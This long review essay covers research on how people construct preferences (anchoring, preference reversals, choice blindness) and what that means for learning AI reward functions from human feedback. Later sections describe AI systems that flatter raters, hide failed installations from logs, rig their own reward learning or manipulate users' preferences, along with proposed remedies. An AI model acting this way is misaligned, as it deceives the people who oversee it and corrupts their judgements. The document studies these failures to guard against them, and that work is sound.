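People probably think differently when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds, so the prize influences the price most. Choosing has no such starting point. This explains why the mismatch between prices and choices runs in one direction, whereas careless answering would produce the opposite reversal as well.

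This finding has one of the best replication records among those that supporters of construction rely on. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports a replication in Las Vegas. David Grether and Charles Plott brought the pattern to economists' attention in 1979, and many later studies have found it robust. But it does not show that the student had no preference. He may like the first bet better and be bad at pricing, in which case we should trust his choice. He may instead price well but choose timidly, and his two answers cannot settle which explanation is right.

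### A price from a social security number

Anchoring experiments are harder to explain away, because the number that influences people's answers has nothing to do with the options. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the best-known one, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

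The same students were consistent about the products' relative value, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above a trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. A student whose number is 25 might accept or refuse the ordinary bottle at $25. If she accepts, she then has to value the better bottle at more than $25 to be consistent with that answer. An economist who saw only her later answers would find an orderly demand curve and might mistake it for a settled preference.

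Like advertising, an early price could therefore defeat the test of shared weights in joint estimation, by influencing the shop and the survey alike.

Ignorance of the product can't fully explain the effect either. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone. One group then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered the same question for 50 cents, and a third saw no figure. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear more tones of various lengths. The averages were 40 cents after the low figure, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents with no figure, although everyone had just heard the sound.

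Attempts to repeat the shopping experiment have had mixed results. A Swedish team, Bergman and co-authors, found a clear effect in 2010. Two years later, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis reported no significant effect on willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept payment (WTA) in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka ran new versions to find out why the results differed in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019). In the table, a ratio of 1 means that the number made no difference.

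| Study | People | Source of the number | Average answer of the top fifth divided by that of the bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Social security number | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Bergman and co-authors | 116 | Social security number | 2.1 and 2.7 (two products) |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Computer | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first study | 116 | Social security number or a deck of cards | 1.3 to 1.9 |
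| Yoon and colleagues, second study | 82 | Deck of cards | 1.3 to 2.2 |

Across these studies, an extra dollar in the irrelevant number adds about 23 cents to what people say they will pay. It made no detectable difference whether the number came from a card or a social security number, or whether students thought they were in a lesson or an experiment. The effect was stronger when the numbers covered the range of prices people found plausible. For example, someone who would never pay more than $15 for chocolates will treat $25 and $75 much the same. Yoon and colleagues think this explains part, but not all, of the null result from 2012.

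The largest single test is also negative. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, and asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it. People with high rolls wanted €6.07 for the bottle and people with low rolls €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. The wines cost €6 or €7.50, so the rolls covered plausible prices. Perhaps people discount a number they have rolled themselves. This explanation fits *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, which finds a large effect overall but a smaller effect or none for random numbers and where money is at stake. It does not fit the students who drew cards and whose valuations still followed them.

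The tone experiment is also disputed. Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to replicate it in 2014. The statistics blog Data Colada replied that all the effects in the replication were smaller, including the effect of the tone's length, and that the anchor's effect relative to the others was similar to the original. The blog also reports successful repetitions of the shopping experiment in a yearly class. On balance, irrelevant numbers often change the prices people state, though usually by much less than the original factor of three.

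### Defending a choice one did not make

People who construct their answers when asked may not notice if someone swaps those answers for different ones. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues had people choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People caught only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and they confidently explained choices they had never made, which the researchers call choice blindness. In later work on moral and political opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

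People also often fail to object when their choices are swapped in the kind of judgement that developers use to train AI systems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to compare chatbot replies. Each saw 20 pairs and picked the better reply in each. Right after four of these choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them why. They objected to only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to share a name with the planet Venus. When the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, was presented as their choice, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

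Some participants noticed more than they said at the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine who had not objected to any swap described what had happened. Others wrote justifications that fitted the reply they had originally picked, so they had retained some trace of that choice.

Wu concludes that the preferences used in AI training depend on how researchers elicit them, but the experiment supports this only indirectly. The website recorded each choice before the swap, and developers use that first choice in ordinary labelling. A person who doesn't notice the swap could still make the same original choice the next day, so a better test would have people judge the same pairs twice. The replies were also short and often mediocre, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Many participants may have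 had almost no preference between the two replies, so the result is weak evidence of how firmly they hold the preferences that matter to them.

The stronger evidence for construction comes from what people do after a swap. In studies that Wu cites, people who wrongly believed they had chosen a face tended to favour it in later choices, and people changed how they intended to vote after experimenters reversed their political answers, so a false report produced a preference. Researchers have found the basic effect with faces, opinions and now chatbot replies. Much of that work comes from the original group, though Wu's study does not.

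Related research examines the reasons people give. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. The shoppers talked about differences in quality, and nobody mentioned position. Wu, who retells the experiment, cites no replication, so the ratio is best read as an illustration.

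It also bears only on self-reports that explain a preference or a choice. A shopper can be correct that she prefers the pair on the right but wrong about why. The smoker may likewise know that he wants to stop but wrongly blame the craving for his purchases, when the real cause is that he passes the shop at the same time every day. This is a bigger problem for learners that use people's explanations of their own mistakes than for learners that use only people's likes and dislikes.

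### Noise, bias and nothing to find

These experiments are sometimes lumped together as proof that people's answers are unreliable, but they involve different problems. We can write an answer as

y = v + b(q) + e

where v is what the thing is worth to the person, b(q) is the shift that question q causes, and e is an error that varies at random and averages zero.

Random error is the easiest kind to deal with because averaging reduces it. If single answers typically miss by $10, the average of 100 independent answers typically misses by $1, and the error approaches zero as the number of answers grows.

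Collecting more answers to the same question does not remove b(q), so the researcher needs a reporting model to correct for it. If an extra dollar in an irrelevant number adds 23 cents, people who have seen $80 should on average state a price about $14 higher than people who have seen $20, and a researcher can subtract the difference. But experiments of this kind measure only how b(q) differs between questions. Adding $5 to v and subtracting $5 from b(q) for every question leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. Treating the group that saw no number as neutral assumes that b(q) is zero for them, but some other cue may have influenced their answers.

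The third possibility is that there is no v. The wine drinker may have a range of $5 to $30, with no price in it that reflects her preferences better than any other. Within that range, her answers depend only on the question, and even a perfect reporting model would have no exact value to recover. This differs from ordinary partial identification, in which the person has an exact value that the data don't determine. The wine drinker's preferences are themselves imprecise, so a reward function that assigns the wine a single number adds precision they lack.

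Even so, she still has many preferences to identify. She would buy the wine at $3, refuse it at $60 and prefer the better bottle at the same price. The anchoring results are fairly consistent with this, since products kept their order while stated prices moved, and anchors had more influence within the range of plausible prices. The results are also consistent with a person having an exact value but being unsure what it is.

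Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than the same number of random ones. Wu trained reward models on a public set of 160,800 human comparisons, some with their labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 30 per cent of the labels at random changed the smaller of two models' rankings on 20 per cent of test pairs, while reversing the same number on only the closest comparisons changed them on 40 per cent. People are most likely to lack a firm preference when a comparison is close, so that is also when how a question is asked is most likely to decide their answer.

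### When nothing depends on the answer

Surveys are also subject to what economists call hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. The meta-analysis *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* draws on 77 studies of this bias. As in joint estimation, it distorts the inferred reward only when people exaggerate what they would pay for some things more than for others.

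One remedy is to let people's answers determine what they buy. In the procedure that Ariely and Yoon used, people state the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is lower than theirs, they buy at the drawn price. Their best strategy is to tell the truth. Someone who values a book at $20 but claims $30 may have to buy it for $25, and if they claim $10, they may miss the chance to buy it for $15.

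Richard Carson and Theodore Groves likewise stress the importance of whether people think their survey answers have consequences. A commuter who expects a survey to bring better trains at someone else's expense has good reason to exaggerate. His answers may then differ from his behaviour because he knows exactly what he wants and is trying to get it. Some of what looks like construction could be strategic answering of this kind, and a reporting model could correct for it if researchers knew what people expected the survey to lead to.

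A lack of real stakes can't explain anchoring, though. The business students could have ended up buying the keyboard, so exaggerating would have cost them money. Across the literature, real stakes weaken anchoring but don't always remove it. People who label data for AI companies are an unusual case because their answers have consequences mostly for other people.

### Preferences that people discover

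Charles Plott argues more generally that people discover their preferences through practice, so a student's first price for a keyboard is only a first guess. He expects the guesses to settle as people make repeated decisions with real consequences, and he thinks the settled answers are the ones economists should care about.

Ariely and colleagues also expect answers to settle, but on whatever value the first decision happened to suggest. The two accounts therefore differ on whether people who start from different numbers settle on the same value. In the tone experiment, everyone priced nine more tones, and the researchers report that the anchor's influence did not fade with experience. Yoon and colleagues asked some students to recall what they had previously paid for similar products, which should have reminded them of their own valuations. Recalling those prices made no clear difference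 to the anchoring effect.

The Amsterdam experiment offers Plott some support. After stating a price for the wine, people traded bottles in groups of two or eight and then stated a price again. The stated prices within each group moved closer together, more so in the larger groups. But people who discover their own tastes have no particular reason to become more like their trading partners. The participants did not know the wine's shop price, so they may have been learning it or following each other.

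There is also evidence that answers to different questions reflect something in common. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones compared what people predict they would choose with what they predict would make them happier, and found that the two mostly agree. If people made up each answer from scratch, we would expect more disagreement. But both answers are forecasts by the same person about the same imagined situation, so a misleading description could bias both the same way.

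### Inferring the reward of someone who is still learning

If Plott is right, a system that watches or questions people will often do so while they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what such a system could infer. In one example, a person tries a range of films before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. The system sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed each film. The results are theorems and involve no experiments with people.

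How much the system can infer depends on how the person learns. One assumption is that they have no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss per evening, compared with always watching the best kind of film, shrinks towards zero. The system can then do almost as well as they do by assuming that whatever they chose last is best. But it can't work out the rest of their preferences. Someone who watches a thriller every evening from the start has no regret whether they like only thrillers or like every genre equally, so the system can't infer what to suggest if the thrillers run out.

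The alternative is that the person follows the softmax rule, using estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. They then keep making some second-best choices, and how often they do so carries information. The system can take the overall share of each choice as if the person had been settled all along, and apply the usual softmax formula:

estimated difference in reward = σ log(share of thrillers / share of romances)

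Suppose the true difference and σ are both 1, so that a settled viewer picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time. A viewer who starts out undecided picks them on half of the first 100 evenings and then settles. After 1,000 evenings, thrillers make up 71 per cent of the total and the estimated difference is 0.89. After 10,000 it is 0.99. The early mistakes stay in the record, but their share of it shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that the rewards are identified up to an added constant if the system knows σ and the person's estimates improve fast enough.

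The theorem also assumes that there is a true reward for the estimates to approach, which advocates of construction deny. A second viewer might happen to start with thrillers and grow to like them because he watches them. His choices could settle at the same 73 per cent, and the system would report the same difference of 1. This hardly matters for suggesting tonight's film, but it matters a great deal if the system chose the first films, because it would then have helped to create the preference it reports.

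Asking the viewer would speed things up, but a report made while someone is still learning what they like describes their current estimate. A person who says after two weeks that they dislike romances may have seen only one. It makes sense to ask how many they have seen before deciding how much to rely on the answer.

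## The case that the learner changes the reports it learns from

A film service that chooses a viewer's first films can help create the taste it later infers from his choices. The same difficulty arises whenever a system can affect the human answers it learns from. It might flatter the people who rate it, hide its mistakes from them or gradually change what they like. The term influence covers these effects and those of the designers, who write the questions and train the raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of a question can shift the preferences people state.

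A system's influence on people's answers is harder to correct for than carelessness or anchoring. Carelessness averages out, and researchers can measure anchoring by showing people different numbers with the same product. But influence depends on the system's policy, which also determines the quality of what people are judging, so influence and quality change together.

### One rise in approval, two possible causes

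Suppose people approve of 50 per cent of a system's answers, and of 80 per cent after its developers have trained it further. In log-odds, the logarithm of approvals divided by refusals, this is a rise from 0 to 1.39. We can write

log[p/(1 − p)] = r(π) + b(π)

where p is the approval rate, π is the system's policy, r(π) is the quality of its answers by the raters' own standards and b(π) is the effect of its influence. For simplicity, let r and b both be zero for the old system.

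The rise of 1.39 could come entirely from quality, entirely from influence, or from any combination of changes in the two that adds up to 1.39. The answers may even have got worse by 0.5 while influence grew by 1.89. More raters would measure the total more precisely but would not show how much comes from each. Testing more policies would not help either, because each new policy adds one approval rate and two unknowns.

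Independent checking can supply the missing equation. Suppose a second group checks the new answers against other sources before judging them, and approves 60 per cent. The log-odds of approval are then 0.41, so better answers account for 0.41 of the rise in log-odds and influence accounts for the remaining 0.98.

This split is correct only if checking removes all the influence and adds no bias of its own. If a third of the influence remains, perhaps because the checkers read the system's confident explanation first, the influence is 1.47 and the new answers are slightly worse than the old ones. If checking makes people stricter, so that they would have approved only 45 per cent of the old answers, the improvement is 0.61 and the influence is 0.78. Developers can test for strictness by having people check the old answers too, but showing that no influence remains is harder.

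Influence also differs from ordinary bias because training can increase it. Suppose further training could make the system either look up more facts, which raises r by 0.4, or adopt a more confident tone, which raises b by 1. Training on approval favours the confident tone. An audit that found little influence before this training is therefore weak evidence about the system afterwards.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats repeatedly refitting a reward model to new comparisons as performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the data it is meant to predict. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated fitting settles on a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The paper points out that this condition generally fails, because a small change in reward can produce a very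 different optimal policy.

That argument is about which outputs people judge rather than how the people change. But even a stable reward model could be wrong. If it rewards a confident tone and that tone persuades the raters, their new answers will agree with the model.

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. Its running example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, banking or medicine. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy. It yields a reward of 10 if the child ends up with the banking reward function, while medicine yields 1 if the child ends up with the medical one.

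In their framework, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R|h), where h is the complete history of the system's actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule P(R|μ) that depends only on the environment μ, which includes what each parent would say, such that

P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) P(μ|h)

with the sum running over all possible environments. The history then matters only as evidence about facts that the system cannot alter. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the average reward function that the system will end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Averaging reward functions means averaging the numbers they assign.

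Whether the child's way of learning has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | No | No |

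If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. If they answer independently, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask, since the chance is one half either way. But their answers may still differ, and then the "right" career depends on which parent the child asked. With the third belief, the child learns nothing by asking, because choosing a parent already determines the career.

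A learner in the third situation will even give up reward to get the easier lesson. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have brought a higher reward by the standards of either banking or medicine. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that it never happens when a system maximises reward under an unriggable process, and that every riggable process would lead to it after a suitable relabelling of the reward functions.

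Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the example of the child with independent parents shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. This matters because a system can gain by influencing such a process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a system plays chess as white or black, and the system normally gets its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets its reward if its own side loses. Each reward function still has an even chance, so the process is unriggable. But the system can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

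Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Any unriggable process leads to the same average rewards, and so to the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process defined on a large enough set of environments. But for the child with independent parents, when both parents say banking, the matching process's reward function is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical one, which nobody would offer as an account of what the child ought to want.

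They then ran the example on a small grid, with money one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. They stipulate that the mother's answer is correct. The standard learner adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and keeps an even mixture of the two rewards if it reaches neither. The counterfactual learner adopts the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother.

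| What the parents say | What the standard learner does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

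The second row is the most worrying for a system that learns from self-reports. The learner's model already predicts that either parent would say medicine, but its reward function changes only if it asks. If it doesn't ask, its reward function keeps half its weight on banking. A system that people correct by answering its questions could similarly gain by not asking any.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

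Raters often judge work they can't fully observe. Someone who asks an assistant to install software may see only a log of its messages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that such a rater forms a belief about what happened and compares attempts by their expected reward under that belief. The comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, with expected reward in place of actual reward.

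Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, while not attempting the installation is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 per cent chance that the assistant made no attempt. The rater therefore values the empty log at −0.6, compared with −5 for a visible error. Training on these judgements favours hiding errors, even though hiding them makes the outcome worse. If the rater put the chance of a hidden failure at 90 per cent, the empty log would be worth −5.4, and training would favour leaving errors visible.

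Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. Raters overestimate the system's work by more, on average, than they would under the truly best policy, and the system's policy also looks better to them. The other failure they describe is overjustification, in which the system reduces raters' underestimation of its work but earns less true reward than the best policy would. For example, an assistant may print a long log that the user dislikes, because a suspicious user would otherwise assume it had skipped the job. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

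They prove a result for cases where what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and the learner treats the rater as having seen everything. If the policy that looks best to raters is not the best one, and the best one does not look best, then the policy that looks best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A rater who already knew exactly how the system behaved, and reasoned perfectly about the environment, would avoid the problem even without seeing anything.

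### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

A learner can do better if it is given the rater's beliefs after each possible observation, because it can then work out which rewards would have produced the rater's comparisons. This sometimes makes the reward identifiable again, but not always. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, and the rater considers the two cases equally likely. The comparisons then fix only the average value of the two cases, say 5. Both could be worth 5, or the installation with error messages left on could be worth 0 and the one with them switched off 10. The learner cannot rule out the second possibility, which would favour switching off error messages.

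Lang and colleagues give the general condition. Let G be the true return function, which assigns each possible sequence of events its total reward, and let B be the matrix of the rater's beliefs. A different return function fits all the comparisons if and only if it equals

G + G′ + c, with BG′ = 0

where c is a constant and G′ is a return function that some reward for individual states could produce. If the only such G′ is zero everywhere, the comparisons identify the return function up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. This holds in their example of the long log, because the one change in returns that the rater would not notice can't come from adding up rewards for individual states. It fails in their example of hidden errors. Potential shaping at least leaves the best policy in the original environment alone, but this ambiguity can change it.

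In four simulated cases, the ordinary method never found the best policy. A method that used the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. In the fourth case, the system still misled the rater. The raters were artificial and behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so the results do not show how well the method would work with people. Lang and colleagues do prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return function, provided the comparisons would identify that function if the beliefs were correct.

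People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a computer did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes raters as forming beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether the program works, and adding up the value of each. It defines a class of "complete" belief models for which no ambiguity remains. But the learner has to know everything about how the rater gives feedback except how much the rater values each feature, which is a very demanding assumption.

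### A new want or an overridden person

In the cases so far, the system affected what the learner was told or what the rater saw, but the rater's reward function stayed the same. A system may also affect what people do afterwards. Suppose the smoker has stopped, but an app shows him tobacco adverts and he starts buying cigarettes again. The app's developers might conclude that he likes smoking after all.

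In an appendix to their paper on irrational agents, Armstrong and Mindermann model such cases by adding a switch to the environment. The person follows a policy that is optimal for a reward function R until the switch is turned on, and then one that is optimal for another reward function, chosen by the system. Their complete policy fits a rational person whose reward function changes from R to the new one when the switch is turned on. It fits equally well a person who has R throughout but whose planner ignores it once the switch is on. On the first reading, the adverts gave the smoker a new want, and on the second, they overrode his reasoning. On a third reading, which also fits, they overrode his reasoning but by coincidence left him pursuing exactly what he now wants.

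Asking him afterwards would not settle it, because his answers are also behaviour that the adverts may have changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann define an override by regret. A system overrides someone if it puts them in a situation where their own policy serves their reward function badly. This definition separates manipulative adverts from informative ones, but only after someone has decided which reward function is the person's own. Oddly, failing to turn an irrational person into a rational one also counts as an override, because the definition compares each action with the best the system could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not capture mental integrity or self-determination.

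A system that is nearly certain of a person's real reward function may still gain by flipping a switch that overrides it with a new one. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10 by the real function. With the switch on, the person would follow a policy worth 9.5 by the real function and 100 by the new one. If the system gives the new function a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the expected value of flipping the switch is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4. The system can search for the new function that makes this sum largest, so being cautious about what people want does not by itself prevent manipulation.

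### Which version of a person to serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the designers know every reward function a person might come to have and how each of the system's actions would change the person's reward function. Even with this knowledge, the designers have to decide which reward function to use at each step.

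In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the next batch +100. The original Bob would never want to see such content, and the later Bob would always want it. No policy is best by both standards. In another example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he lived as one he would come to hate it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

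| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | It pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early wants, and it makes Derek a miserable poet |
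| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | It gives no credit for helping people develop better wants, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their wants develop | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
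| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on engagement come closest to the first objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual training of language models to the second, since raters judge replies after reading them. A model can then score well by flattering the rater. The comparisons are loose, but they help explain how training can reward manipulation that nobody intended.

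Planning over shorter periods makes some kinds of influence less likely and others more likely. Converting Bob increases reward only from the third step, so a system that looks two steps ahead has no incentive to do it. But clickbait brings reward at once and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also prove that if a person can change only once and irreversibly, and the average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, then a long enough planning period always makes the change worthwhile by real-time reward.

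If the conspiracy theories in Bob's case were replaced with exercise classes that he hates at first and comes to love, every number in the model could stay the same, yet many people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that retelling such a story can reverse our judgement of the influence without changing the model. Even full knowledge of what each version of a person wants may therefore not be enough to identify the right objective. They don't see this as a reason to give up, since people help friends whose wants change without having a theory of how to do it.

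### Remedies and their assumptions

One remedy is to collect reports before people have used the system. In the approval example, people could write down what they want from an answer before seeing any, and others could apply those standards. The system then couldn't influence the standards, though the designers who ask for them still could. This remedy assumes that people can judge kinds of output they have never seen, and that the system should serve what they wanted at first. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns from a user called Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, although Charlie might otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the chatbot has kept his views from changing, he will give the same answers.

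Researchers could instead decide at random who uses which system. Suppose one group uses the new system for a month while another keeps the old one, and both then judge the same answers. If the first group approves 65 per cent and the second 55 per cent, using the new system has raised approval by 0.42 in log-odds. The quality of the answers can't explain the gap, since both groups judged the same ones. The comparison assumes that the groups don't affect each other and that similar people drop out of each. It also misses any influence the two systems share and doesn't show whether the first group learned something useful or merely lowered its standards.

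A learner could also correct the answers with a model of the influence, as Lang and colleagues do with the rater's beliefs, but more comparisons cannot make up for a bad model. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem in which the learner sees only part of the situation and must estimate the hidden part. More comparisons shrink one term in their bound on the error in the learned reward, but not the term that comes from mistakes in the learner's model. Their guarantee also requires the effect of the past on the hidden part to fade quickly, so if the hidden part is a person's opinions, the guarantee would not cover a lasting change of mind.

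The remaining approach is to remove the system's incentive to influence people. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a system told to pursue whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. But if it is told to pursue what someone would have written had the system never been switched on, it gains nothing by doing so, because its own note is no evidence of what that person would have written. They show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable in this way. However, designers have to specify the hypothetical case in advance, including what counts as asking a person, and the system has to work out what would have happened in it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to prevent influence may have to give up some ability to correct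 the system later.

A looser version permits limited influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", a limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from the path they would have taken under a baseline policy. How much influence this allows depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with no teaching, a good tutoring system changes its pupils a great deal, but compared with a human tutor it may change them very little. The paper suggests a human tutor as the baseline for education, which assumes that the tutor's influence is acceptable.

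A system can still influence people's reports after the incentive to do so is removed. Developers might give it a more confident tone only to shorten its answers, and approval could still rise because the tone persuades people. The developers would need judgements that had been checked to find out how much of the rise came from better answers.

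## How far comparisons narrow the reward, and what that assumes about how people answer

Whether people's comparisons of outcomes settle anything about the reward that behaviour leaves open depends on how people arrive at them. This is true even if people answer sincerely, nobody has influenced them, and a learner can ask as many questions as it likes. Econometricians who treat reports as a second measurement expect the answers to settle some of what is open, while someone who regards a report as more behaviour expects them to settle none of it.

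### Changes that leave no trace

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out the most a learner could know about a reward function from each kind of data. They look for every change to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged. No amount of that data would let a learner tell the original reward from the changed one.

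Skalse and colleagues allow rewards to depend on where a step leads as well as on the action, which creates another ambiguity besides potential shaping. Suppose the bus reaches the gym one time in five. Someone may find every attempt worth −1, or may find an attempt worth 3 when the bus arrives and −2 when it doesn't. The average is −1 either way, and only the average affects whether they set out. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change redistribution.

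The table lists the changes to the reward that comparisons cannot reveal. This list holds if clips can have any length, noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known σ, and noiseless comparisons always favour the clip with the higher total reward.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that stay invisible |
|---|---|
| Softmax choices | Shaping; redistribution |
| Choices that are always the best available | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
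| Noisy comparisons of clips | Changes to steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping that gives every starting state the same number; changes to steps that nobody can reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Changes to steps that cannot happen; a change of units; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and single steps in the same order |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete histories | Everything invisible to the noisy ones; a change of units; possibly more |

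Noisy comparisons of clips reveal by far the most about the reward. A clip shows where each step led, so people can judge a wait for the bus differently depending on whether the bus came. A clip can also be a single step or empty, and comparing the two shows whether the step is worth more than nothing.

Comparisons of complete histories reveal less about the reward than comparisons of partial ones. If every history starts at home, shaping changes all the totals by the same amount, because its bonuses cancel everywhere except at the start. In the gym example, going and returning for ever is worth 2/3 under both the hard-trip and the easy-trip reward, and staying in for ever is worth 0 under both. Comparing only complete histories therefore can't show whether someone minds the bus ride.

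Noisy answers can be more informative than perfect ones. Returning from the gym is worth 3 under the hard-trip reward and 1 under the easy-trip reward, and staying in is worth 0 under both. A person who never slips will always choose the clip of returning under either reward. With σ at 1, a person who sometimes slips will choose it 95 per cent of the time under the hard-trip reward and 73 per cent under the easy-trip reward, so how often they slip shows how strong their preference is. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this works only because the learner knows exactly how the chance of a slip depends on the difference in reward. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the strength of a preference.

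If people answer without noise, the learner may know only the order of three outcomes, not whether the middle one is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. That matters whenever actions have uncertain results. Asking people to choose between gambles provides this information. Comparing long clips can provide some of it, because people then have to weigh one good step against several dull ones.

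### What a second source adds

When a learner combines two kinds of data, the only changes to the reward left undetected are those that would alter neither kind. Skalse and colleagues prove that the combination narrows the reward further than either source alone if each source rules out rewards that the other allows. For example, softmax choices with a known σ fix the units of reward but not the shaping, while noiseless comparisons of clips restrict the shaping but not the units.

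Under the table's assumptions, a learner with unlimited noisy comparisons of clips would gain nothing from also watching the person, because the comparisons would already reveal everything about the reward that the person's behaviour could. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward within a single environment, and they expect collecting data in several environments to help more.

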